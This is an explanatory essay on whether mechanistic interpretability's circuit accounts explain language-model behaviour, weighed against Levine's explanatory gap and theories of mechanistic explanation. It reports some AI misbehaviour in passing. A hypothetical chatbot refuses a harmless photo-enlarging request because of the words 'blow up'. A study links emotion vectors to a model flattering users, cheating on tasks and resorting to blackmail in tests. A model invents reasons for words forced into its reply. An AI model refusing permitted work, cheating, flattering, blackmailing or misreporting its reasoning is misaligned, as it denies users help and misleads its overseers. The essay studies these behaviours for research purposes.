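# Does mechanistic interpretability explain why a neural network acts as it does?

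## What a circuit account is, and three meanings of "why did the model do that?"

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the parts inside a trained neural network and how they combine to produce its outputs. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look for the internal steps by which a model finishes a rhyme, adds two numbers or refuses a request, and they test their findings by altering those steps and seeing how the output changes. Not everyone agrees that these findings explain the model's behaviour, which here means whatever the model outputs or does in response to inputs, including what it says about itself.

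### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network transforms these lists layer by layer and ends with a score for every token that could come next. Along the way, it multiplies by numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which stay fixed after training. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. One complete run from input to scores is a forward pass. A program then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

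Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons, which are layers of artificial neurons, transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the state of the network at any layer is the encoded input plus all contributions so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this additive structure as central to mechanistic work because it lets a researcher separate one component's contribution from the rest.

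Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers start with random values and feed the model an enormous body of text. At each position they compare the model's probabilities with the token that really came next. The loss is a number that records how bad the prediction was, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, an algorithm computes the slope of the loss (how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly) and moves the weight a small step the other way:

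new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The model makes trillions of such predictions during training. Developers then usually train it further using ratings of whole answers, and a chatbot learns much of its habit of refusing dangerous requests in these later rounds.

Developers write the training procedure, and training sets the weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms their systems learn, and in almost all cases do not. The AI company Anthropic says in its 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its model Claude uses to solve problems are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, compares the work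 to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds and the plant grows, but the gardener still has no idea how it works.

### Features and circuits

Researchers need units larger than single weights to describe what training has produced. The basic unit is the feature, a property of the input or of the model's processing that the network represents as a neuron or a direction in its activations. A direction is a particular weighted sum of many activations. In a layer with 4,000 activations, for example, one weighted sum might be high whenever the text is in French and low otherwise.

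Researchers first hoped to match features to single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so many features have to share neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, try to clear up two uses of the word "feature". Some researchers mean the neuron or direction, which philosophers would call the vehicle of a representation, while others mean the property it stands for, its content. A researcher can establish that activation along a direction rises on French text and still be wrong that the direction represents French, since it might represent accented letters. Barez and colleagues also ask for causal evidence that changing the direction changes the behaviour connected with the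 property.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The textbook case is the induction circuit, which requires two attention heads and lets a small transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Odile" and later contains "Aunt" again. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Odile" also holds information about "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", a head in the next layer uses that information to locate "Odile" and raises its score as the next token.

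A description of a behaviour in terms of the features and circuits that produce it is a circuit account.

### How researchers build a circuit account

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps, which they say also apply to engines and software. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails the test, the researcher has to revise it or divide the network differently.

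The test is usually an intervention: changing or removing an internal component and observing what happens to the output. In activation patching, a widely used form, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and transplants activations from one run into the other. For the induction circuit, one text could contain "Aunt Odile ... Aunt" and the other "Uncle Odile ... Aunt". The researcher takes the output of the first-layer head from the "Uncle" text, inserts it into the run on the "Aunt" text, and lets the rest of the computation go ahead as normal. The effect of a component S is then

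effect of S = score in the normal run − score in the run with S replaced

where the score might be the margin by which "Odile" beats other names. If that margin is 4 in the normal run and 1 after the swap, the head accounts for 3 of the 4 points on this input. Researchers also ask about the circuit as a whole. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they overwrite everything else. Removal can mislead, though. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the work of one that researchers have switched off.

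Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding the parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. Its training penalises both errors in the reconstructed activations and the use of many dictionary items at once. Researchers hope that each item will then stand for one recognisable thing. To identify that thing, they (or, increasingly, other language models) read the passages on which the item is most active and give it a label such as "legal language" or "refusal".

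An attribution graph shows how such features act on one another for a single prompt. In the version Anthropic published in 2025, researchers first build a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but replaces the multilayer perceptrons with sparse, labelled features. For each pair of active features, they then compute how much the earlier one raises or lowers the later one's activation. Pruning leaves a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt through a few layers of labelled features to the next token. The replacement model only approximates the original, so experiments are needed to test how well these graphs perform.

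### The complete account that nobody wants

Nothing in a model is hidden from its developers, who can print out every weight and record every activation, which is far more than neuroscientists can do with a brain. The weights and the input determine the score of each possible token, and only the draw of each token is random. A complete low-level account of any behaviour is therefore available before anyone studies it. It lists the numbers that went in, the multiplications that followed and the token that came out. But nobody calls that understanding. As Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

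One reason is size, since no one could read a billion multiplications. But even a reader with unlimited patience might be no better off, because the printout doesn't show which steps mattered to a given answer or which other questions would have produced the same one.

Predictive power does not settle what counts as an explanation either. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Anyone who holds the weights can already predict the model's behaviour on any input by running it. Their definition can exclude this only by requiring that the prediction use knowledge of mechanisms. A circuit account leaves out nearly all of the arithmetic and is less exact than a full printout of it, yet people are inclined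 to call the circuit account, not the printout, an explanation.

### Three questions about one refusal

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot how to blow up an old photograph of her grandmother to poster size, and it replies that it can't help. She asks why it refused.

She may want to know which internal steps produced the refusal, and a circuit account answers that question. Perhaps the words "blow up" activated a feature for explosives, which activated features for harmful requests and then for refusal, and these raised the score of "I" as the first word of "I can't help with that". An engineer could check by suppressing the explosives feature and seeing whether the model gives advice about scanners and print shops instead. Research in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traces a real refusal of a weapons request along much the same path. The researchers found no features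 specific to the request as a whole, and the features for the weapon seem to have produced the refusal. Such a mechanism could easily misfire on a harmless sentence containing an alarming word.

Or she may want to know how the model came to be built that way. She then needs a training explanation, which describes the objective, data and learning process that produced the network. Perhaps the examples of requests to refuse were full of the phrase "blow up", and hardly any examples penalised refusing an innocent request. Someone could know every step that led to the refusal without knowing this. They could also know how the model was trained without knowing the steps, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical outputs may rely on radically different computations.

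She may also be asking for the chatbot's reason for refusing, as she might ask a shop assistant for theirs. A reason explanation cites what an agent believed, wanted or took to count in favour of an action. The shop assistant might say, "I thought you were asking about explosives." The matching answer for the chatbot would be that it took the request to concern explosives and took that to count in favour of refusing. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or reasons. Asking the chatbot does not avoid this difficulty, since its reply is also behaviour that needs explaining.

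Some writers avoid the ambiguity by using separate terms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) assigns "why?" to explainability and "how?" to interpretability. In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr warned in *Cause and Effect in Biology* that "why?" may mean "how come?" or "what for?". He asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The ultimate causes lay in the history of the species. Insect-eaters that stayed for the winter would starve, and selection had given warblers a genetic constitution that responds to the season. Mayr held that a complete understanding needs both kinds of cause, and that many heated disputes in biology arose because one side was talking about proximate causes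 and the other about ultimate ones. In these terms, the internal steps of the chatbot's refusal are its proximate causes, and its training supplies the ultimate ones.

Most biologists still accept the distinction, but not all do. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) argues that it breaks down where organisms alter the conditions that select them, as earthworms do when they rework the soil their descendants will live in.

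The neuroscientist David Marr divided explanations differently, by level of description. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds because the rules people find fair for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them, such as carrying digits. The bottom level is the physical device. Marr thought that studying only neurons to understand perception is like studying only feathers to understand flight, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. A circuit account of the refusal belongs mainly to the middle level,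 while the top level covers what a refusal is supposed to achieve and whether this one achieved it.

Neither scheme has an obvious place for the shop assistant's kind of answer. Marr's top level includes a "why", but the cash register does not treat anything as a reason to add. Mayr said that a migrating bird and a programmed computer both act purposefully, but he meant only that a program directs their behaviour towards an end.

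In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine argued that a complete physical account of pain would still not explain why pain feels as it does. Critics of mechanistic interpretability make a similar complaint about circuits. If researchers have a correct circuit account of some behaviour, such as the refusal to enlarge a photograph, have they explained why the model behaved as it did, or only described what went on inside it?

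## Levine's explanatory gap, and how much of it applies to behaviour

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, built the argument about pain out of an older one. In the early 1970s the philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that pain cannot be a physical state. Levine kept the intuition behind that argument, rejected its conclusion and drew a weaker one about what physical accounts explain. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a pain or the look of a red apple.)

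### Kripke's argument, turned into one about knowledge

Kripke compared two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Philosophers use C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever physical state turns out to go with pain. On Kripke's theory, identity statements such as "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" are necessarily true if they are true at all, because a thing cannot fail to be itself. Yet both seem as if they could have been false. Kripke could explain this impression away for heat. People who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that warms the skin and makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. This explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Anyone who imagines the feeling without C-fibres firing has therefore imagined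 pain without C-fibres firing. Kripke concluded that pain and the firing of C-fibres are not identical.

Levine thought this went too far. What we can imagine depends on our ideas, which may not match the structure of the world, so pain may well be the firing of C-fibres even though we can picture one without the other. But the impression that one could exist without the other persists for pain, while the similar impression about heat disappears. Levine's answer was that the statement about heat explains everything there is to explain about heat, while the statement about pain leaves something out. He called this the explanatory gap, a gap in our understanding that could exist even if materialism is true.

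Before anyone knew about molecules, people knew heat by what it did. It expanded mercury, made some gases rise and caused sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do these things, and once we see that, "there is nothing more we need to understand". (The sensation of warmth is an exception, but Levine counts that as part of the problem about experience.)

Pain also has a causal role. A pin pierces the skin, nerve endings excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off movements that pull the hand away. Levine accepts that this explains the causal role, which he considers an important part of our concept of pain. But the concept also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibres makes them fit that feeling better than any other. Levine makes the same point about colour. Even if scientists had a full physical account of what happens when someone looks at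 a ripe apple or a ripe cucumber, we could just as easily imagine the apple's process going with the experience of green and the cucumber's with the experience of red.

Many materialists at the time preferred functionalism, which identifies a mental state with its causal role rather than with a particular kind of tissue. Levine argued that functionalism leaves the gap open. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined the whole nation of China organised to satisfy the complete functional description of pain, and it seems possible that the nation as a whole would feel nothing. Circuit accounts are functional descriptions too, so this part of the argument applies to them. If a language model had feelings, a circuit account would not explain why they felt as they did.

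### Brute facts and the pain of other creatures

An obvious reply is that explanation has to stop somewhere. In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Physicists measure the gravitational constant G and do not derive it from anything more basic. Still, nobody feels that the fall of an apple is unexplained on that account. Perhaps the link between C-fibres and the feeling of pain is one more fact of this sort.

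Levine admits to having no theory of intelligibility that would settle the objection. Levine's main reply is that G is a feature of the universe at its most basic level, whereas consciousness appears only in highly organised physical systems, and it would be odd for a primitive fact to first appear there. Levine also thinks materialists must deny that this happens. As Levine understands materialism, every higher-level phenomenon has some physical mechanism that makes its occurrences intelligible, so a science such as psychology should contain no brute fact like the value of G.

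This argument rests on what materialists should expect, and a materialist could expect less. Levine adds that the gap would explain why the link between pain and bodily processes keeps seeming contingent. John Locke held that God attached sensations to bodily processes arbitrarily and could have done it differently. Levine says that as long as two things seem arbitrarily joined in this way, we will be able to imagine one without the other.

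The gap also makes it hard to know whether physically different beings, including machines, feel what we feel. Aliens might behave in every way as if they shared our pains but have nervous systems that run on fluid, with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres would fire. Whether they feel pain as we do depends on whether pain is identical with the firing of C-fibres alone, or with either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. Levine sees no possible evidence that could decide between these, because everything we observe in ourselves fits both. Identifying pain with a functional state instead does not help, since we would then have to say how similar an alien's functional organisation must be to ours.

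If we knew which properties of C-fibres explained the feeling, we could check whether D-valves had them. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had proposed looking at causal role instead. He argued that if C-fibres alone explain the effects of pain in humans, the disjunctive state (C-fibres or D-valves) is not a legitimate candidate. Levine replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that the causal role of pain explains how it feels.

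### Why water has to boil

Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993) states the argument more exactly. It replaces the example of heat with the fact that water boils at 212°F (100°C) at sea level.

Molecules of H₂O move at different speeds. Some of the fastest ones near the surface evaporate, because they have enough energy to overcome the attraction of their neighbours and escape into the air. The strength of that attraction determines the vapour pressure, the pressure that escaping molecules exert. Heating the water makes its molecules move faster on average, which raises the vapour pressure. When the vapour pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere, the water boils, and large bubbles form inside the liquid and burst at the surface.

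Someone who follows a sufficiently detailed version of this story cannot conceive of H₂O failing to boil at that temperature, provided that the rest of chemistry stays the same. They can also work out why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, where the air pressure is lower. Levine generalises the point. An account explains a phenomenon only if, given the facts it cites, we cannot conceive of the phenomenon failing to occur. This is Levine's test. In symbols, if A stands for the facts in the account and B for the phenomenon, then

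A explains B only if "A and not B" is inconceivable.

The explanation of why H₂O boils at 212°F passes the test because it shows that H₂O could not have done otherwise, even though some other liquid might boil at that temperature too. Explanations of pain fail because, however much we learn about the nervous system, we can still imagine all its activity going on without any feeling.

Levine sides with the view that to explain something is to show how it follows from something else. Levine had already warned in 1983 that deduction is not enough, because anyone can deduce facts about pain by adding "pain is the firing of C-fibres" to the premises. An explanation also doesn't have to cite a general law. The philosopher Robert Cummins had pointed out that we sometimes explain a creature's capacity, such as recognising faces, by describing the mechanism behind it. Levine agrees and says that the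 test applies here too. If the mechanism explains the capacity, we cannot conceive of a creature that has the mechanism and lacks the capacity.

"Boiling" is not a term in molecular physics, so an account of molecules can explain boiling only if something connects the two. Levine divides the explanation into two stages. First, we analyse the everyday concept, largely by reflection, to identify the causal role it describes. Water, for example, is the stuff that is liquid at room temperature, freezes and boils at certain temperatures, and so on. Scientists then use experiments to find the mechanism that fills that role. To explain why water is colourless, for instance, we have to connect "colourless" with the way a substance reflects light before we can use chemistry to explain why water reflects light that way.

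For qualia, the problem starts at the first stage. We identify water by its effects, but we seem to identify the look of red by having the experience. If our concept of that look is not the concept of a causal role, finding what fills some causal role cannot explain the look.

The two-stage picture depends on a theory of concepts, which Levine says he does not have. If every belief about what water does were part of the concept of water, each new discovery would change what we mean by "water". Yet every attempt to separate the essential beliefs from the rest seems to meet a counterexample. In *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, Seeger finds two versions of the argument in Levine's writings. The earlier version relies heavily on conceptual analysis and treats reductive explanation as deduction. This description fits the 1993 paper.

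### Applying the test to a network

Neither of Levine's papers discusses neural networks. What follows is an application of the view to a case outside them.

The gap is between what a state does and how it feels, and behaviour is part of what a state does. Levine says that explaining how felt states contribute to behaviour is "a job that a physicalist theory can presumably accomplish", and that arguments from conceivability give no reason to doubt it. The same goes for capacities and mechanisms in general. So anyone who accepts Levine's view should expect the model's refusal to enlarge a grandmother's photograph to be explicable. At the first stage, we define a refusal, perhaps as text that declines a request. At the second, researchers look for the features and circuits that lead from such requests to such text. Once they have found them, nothing seems to remain unexplained in the way that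 the feel of pain did. A critic who says that circuits leave behaviour unexplained in principle therefore needs an argument other than Levine's.

The step from the weights to the output also involves no brute fact, because nobody can coherently imagine the same multiplications and additions giving different totals. Each token is drawn at random, so this applies to the probability of a reply, such as a 97 per cent chance of "I can't help with that", and not to the reply itself.

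Real circuit accounts contain far less than the full arithmetic, and this is where they can fail. Suppose that the induction circuit supplies 3 of the 4 points by which "Odile" beats the other names. In simplified form,

margin = contribution of the circuit + contribution of everything else

An account of the circuit alone explains the 3 points, but it does not rule out that the rest of the network contributes −5, which would make the network favour another name. We can therefore conceive of the circuit working exactly as described without the behaviour occurring. Measuring the other components would close this gap, but no measurement of C-fibres would close the corresponding gap for pain.

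Levine's example also assumes that the rest of chemistry stays the same. That assumption is safe because chemists know what the rest of chemistry is and have tested it on thousands of substances. A circuit account assumes that the rest of the network stays the same, which includes billions of weights that nobody has interpreted. Experiments would have to show how often these weights make a circuit account fail.

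Levine asks only whether this circuit, in this network, makes this output inevitable. A circuit can therefore pass his test even if another model produces the same output by a different computation. Similarly, the explanation of why water boils at 212°F doesn't depend on whether other liquids boil at that temperature.

Difficulties can also arise at the first stage. "The model printed these words" describes only a causal role, but "the model lied" describes more than that if lying requires a belief and an intention to mislead. A circuit account could then explain why the model produced each word of a false statement without showing whether the statement was a lie, because nobody had settled what would have to be true of a network for it to believe something. This gap would be in our understanding of the concepts of belief and intention, and philosophers could close it by finding a good causal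 analysis of them.

Meeting the test may also not be enough. The printout of every multiplication meets it perfectly, which is the basis for the objection that entailment is not understanding.

### Do even ordinary explanations pass?

All this assumes that Levine was right about water. Block and Stalnaker (1999) disagreed in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, arguing that science explains water even though truths about water do not follow from physics by reflection alone. If so, failing the test is not evidence that an explanation is missing, either for water or for pain.

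One of Block and Stalnaker's arguments uses Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different composition, XYZ. They imagine giving a woman on Earth, who has never heard of molecules, a complete theory of physics and a description, in the language of physics, of some H₂O boiling. They argue that she could not deduce that it is boiling, because for all she knows she lives somewhere like Twin Earth, where the word "boil" applies to a different process. She would first need to know that the theory describes the stuff around her, which she could learn only from experience.

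Block and Stalnaker also imagine a non-physical "ghost heat" that exists alongside the motion of molecules and has the same effects. All of physics could be true in such a world, but heat would not simply be molecular motion. We reject this idea because it is needlessly complicated, and they think we learned to prefer simplicity from science, not from the meaning of "heat". They think we accept that water is H₂O because the identity makes the best sense of the evidence. They add, in a sentence that Chalmers and Jackson quote, "Identities don't have explanations." If they are right, it would be a mistake to demand an explanation of why pain is identical to a state of the brain.

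Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that these cases only show that the premises were incomplete. They list four ingredients:

- P, all the truths of microphysics, including its laws
- Q, all the truths about what experiences are like
- T, a statement that this is all there is
- I, a marker that says "you are here"

They claim that these together imply ordinary truths about the natural world, such as that water boils at 100°C, and that an ideal reasoner could see this without further experience. The woman who has never heard of molecules lacks I. Ghost heat is possible only if we leave out T.

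They say the deduction does not need a definition of "water", and support this with an example from the theory of knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but readers can tell that it is not knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge and failed. So a good enough description of a case can settle whether a concept applies, without a definition.

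Chalmers and Jackson go on to argue that if an identity between pain and a brain state could not be deduced in this way, the explanation would have to include it as an extra, unexplained principle. That principle would play the same role as a law of nature linking mind to matter, and the explanation would have the same structure as a dualist's. The principle would connect pain to the brain state, but the explanatory gap would remain.

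Chalmers and Jackson have an answer to both counterexamples, but it does not refute Block and Stalnaker's point about how scientists come to accept identities. The deduction is idealised, and no human could perform it. Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person attached to a supercomputer and a virtual-reality device, and they agree that people do not usually discover identities by deduction.

The deduction is much less far-fetched for circuits, because a computer carries out the whole step from weights to scores every time the model runs. The extra premises have ordinary counterparts here. "That is all" would have to exclude a separate filter that replaces the model's answers with a standard refusal before the user sees them. "You are here" would have to specify which version of the model handled the request. An explanation of the photograph refusal could be wrong about either of these even if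 every claim about the circuit were true.

The step from scores to a label such as "refusal" or "deception" is less secure. Chalmers and Jackson defend their thesis for truths about natural phenomena such as water and life. They set aside psychological, social and evaluative truths, though they are inclined to think the thesis holds for those too. "Refused" is partly a social word, and "deceived" is a psychological one. If Block and Stalnaker are right, this hardly matters. Researchers could accept, without deducing it, that a certain direction in the activations is the model's representation of explosives, because that hypothesis accounts for the evidence better than its rivals. A circuit account could then explain the model's behaviour even if it fell short of Levine's test.

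Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, looks for gaps one level further down, between a water molecule and its two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Some metaphysicians hold that atoms never compose anything and that there are only atoms in various arrangements. Schaffer does not believe this, but finds no contradiction in it. A universe with the same atoms but no molecules would even look the same, because nothing visible marks the point at which three atoms become one thing. It therefore seems conceivable that the atoms could exist without the molecule.

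Suppose that there is a molecule. Its mass still does not follow from logic. In Newtonian physics

mass of H₂O = mass of H + mass of H + mass of O

but this is a substantive principle, and it is false in special relativity. Schaffer concludes that gaps are everywhere and that the one between brain and experience is not special in this respect. Principles of "grounding", which state how less basic things depend on more basic ones, bridge each gap much as laws of nature connect causes with their effects.

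Levine could reply that nobody is puzzled about whether three bonded atoms make a molecule. Schaffer's explanation is that we know the principles of composition so well that we move from parts to whole without noticing, whereas our acquaintance with our own experience makes it easy to imagine that experience being absent.

On Schaffer's view, a circuit account can rely on a principle to get from the parts to the behaviour of the whole, as long as researchers state the principle. Networks are an unusually favourable case because the step from weights to scores is mathematics, which Schaffer exempts from the claim that gaps are everywhere. Researchers also did not have to discover the rule that each component adds its output to a running total, because the designers of the transformer wrote it into the architecture. The principles that remain open concern functions. For example, researchers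 still need to say when the two heads of the induction circuit count as a mechanism for continuing patterns and when they merely happen to be active at the same time.

Papineau (2011) rejects the search for a gap in our explanations and attributes the impression of one entirely to a stubborn intuition that the mind is not physical. This diagnosis does not transfer easily to circuits, since few people have a similar intuition about the network's refusal to enlarge a photograph. If critics still find circuit accounts unsatisfying, their dissatisfaction must have some other source.

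### When a model reports a feeling

Suppose a chatbot writes, "I feel anxious about this." The sentence is behaviour, and a circuit could explain why the model produced it. That explanation does not settle whether the model feels anything, which is Levine's original question. Two lines of research from Anthropic show how far researchers can explain such reports.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether models can report on their own internal states. Conversation cannot settle this, because the training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can imitate them without any access to its own processing. Lindsey therefore put a known state into the model and checked whether its reports changed accordingly. To represent a word such as "bread", the experiment recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about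 bread" and subtracted the average for other words. It then added the resulting list of numbers, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model answered a question:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. With injections at the best strength and at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time across 50 randomly chosen words. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models tested never claimed to detect one.

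A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey also had to rule out the possibility that injections simply push the model towards saying yes. The same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. Random vectors worked much less well, and the model detected them in only 9 trials out of 100 even when they were injected at a far greater strength.

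The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what was happening. Models that had completed only the first phase of training, predicting text, showed no net ability.

A second experiment tested whether a model keeps track of what it intended to say. The researcher forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If the researcher had injected the concept of bread into its activations earlier in the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the forced word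 did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the text. The invented reasons are grounds for caution about models' accounts of their own reasoning.

These results support the claim that some of a model's statements about its internal states causally depend on those states. The support is limited because the method creates a situation that never occurs in training and because Lindsey tried only a few wordings of each question. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is a collection of circuits that each do one narrow job. In some trials the model also described an emotional reaction to the injection. The experiment could not test whether those descriptions were accurate, and Lindsey warns that they may be made up.

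Later work has narrowed the claim and begun to identify the mechanism. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open-source models and found that the models could often tell that something was abnormal but not what it was. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues traced the detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features in the model's later layers promote a default answer of "No". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes".

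By Levine's test, this circuit account explains the introspective report but not whether the system feels anything. If the gates produce the "No" and the injection shuts them off, it is hard to see how the score of "Yes" could fail to rise, as long as the rest of the network does not interfere. But it is as easy to imagine all of this happening in a system that feels nothing as in one that has experiences, and the circuit gives no reason to favour either.

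In Anthropic's other study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character experiences that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a direction for each emotion, or "emotion vector".

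The vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one check, the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous amounts, and the vectors' activations changed with it.

They then asked whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. From the choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, like a chess player's rating. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

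Correlations do not show that the vectors do anything, so Sofroniew and colleagues intervened. They added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities, left the other half alone and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the altered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that one option beats another is

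1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in points. A gain of 212 would turn an even contest into one that the activity wins about 77 per cent of the time, and a loss of 303 would reduce its chance to about 15 per cent. The researchers tested 35 vectors in this way, and those that had correlated most strongly with preference also tended to shift it most. The vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios.

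Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that the patterns do not imply any subjective experience. Their method supports this caution, because they derived the vectors from stories about other people, and the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text. When a user writes that someone is breaking into the apartment and the phone is nearly dead, the "afraid" vector becomes active just before the model replies. This may reflect the user's fear, the tone that a good answer should take, or something about the model's own state, and the activation alone is not enough to tell which.

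In Levine's terms, such a study treats a preference as a causal role and identifies part of the mechanism that fills it. This can be a good explanation of behaviour whether or not the model has experiences. Whether a language model feels anything remains an open question, as it does for the aliens with D-valves, but the evidence for feeling is weaker in the model's case. The aliens showed every behavioural and functional sign of pain, and they had not learned to talk about it by predicting human text. Further experiments on activations can show how closely a model's functional organisation resembles ours, but not how close the resemblance must be for the model to feel anything.

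Some philosophers think the concept of fear is just the concept of a causal role. They deny that there is an explanatory gap, so for them measurements like these bear directly on whether a model is afraid. They would have to weigh the other findings against one from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activations the way fear persists in a frightened person, although the model could achieve something similar by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

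## The view that a circuit account does explain behaviour

Levine's test allows a circuit account to explain behaviour, but it does not show that any existing account does. Defenders of circuit accounts usually start from what biologists already accept as an explanation. To explain how one nerve cell passes a signal to the next, a biologist looks for the parts involved and finds out what each does. If she succeeds, her colleagues accept the result as an explanation rather than only a description. Defenders think circuit accounts should be judged by the same standard.

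### Mechanisms and interventions

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, turned this practice into a theory of explanation. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. In the nerve cells, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors. One cell releases the molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the other cell, changing its voltage. On their view, describing these steps explains how the signal gets across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists their definition among the three that philosophers cite most often.

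The description also has to be continuous. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, such as diffusing or binding. When scientists cannot say which activity an arrow stands for, Machamer and colleagues call this "an explanatory gap". This gap differs from Levine's because further research can identify the missing activity. Their standard is also easier to meet than Levine's test, since a mechanism only has to work in the same way "for the most part". They developed the theory for molecular biology and neurobiology and left open how far it extends, so applying it to neural networks needs a separate argument.

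Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, proposed a criterion that does not depend on biology. An explanation must show both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under other conditions. A falling barometer leads us to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather, so the barometer does not explain the storm. For Hitchcock and Woodward, an ideal intervention on a cause affects the outcome only through that cause. Moving a plant to a warmer room to test the effect of temperature is not an ideal intervention if the room is also brighter. Activation patching comes close to the ideal, because every later difference in the run follows from the one change the researcher made.

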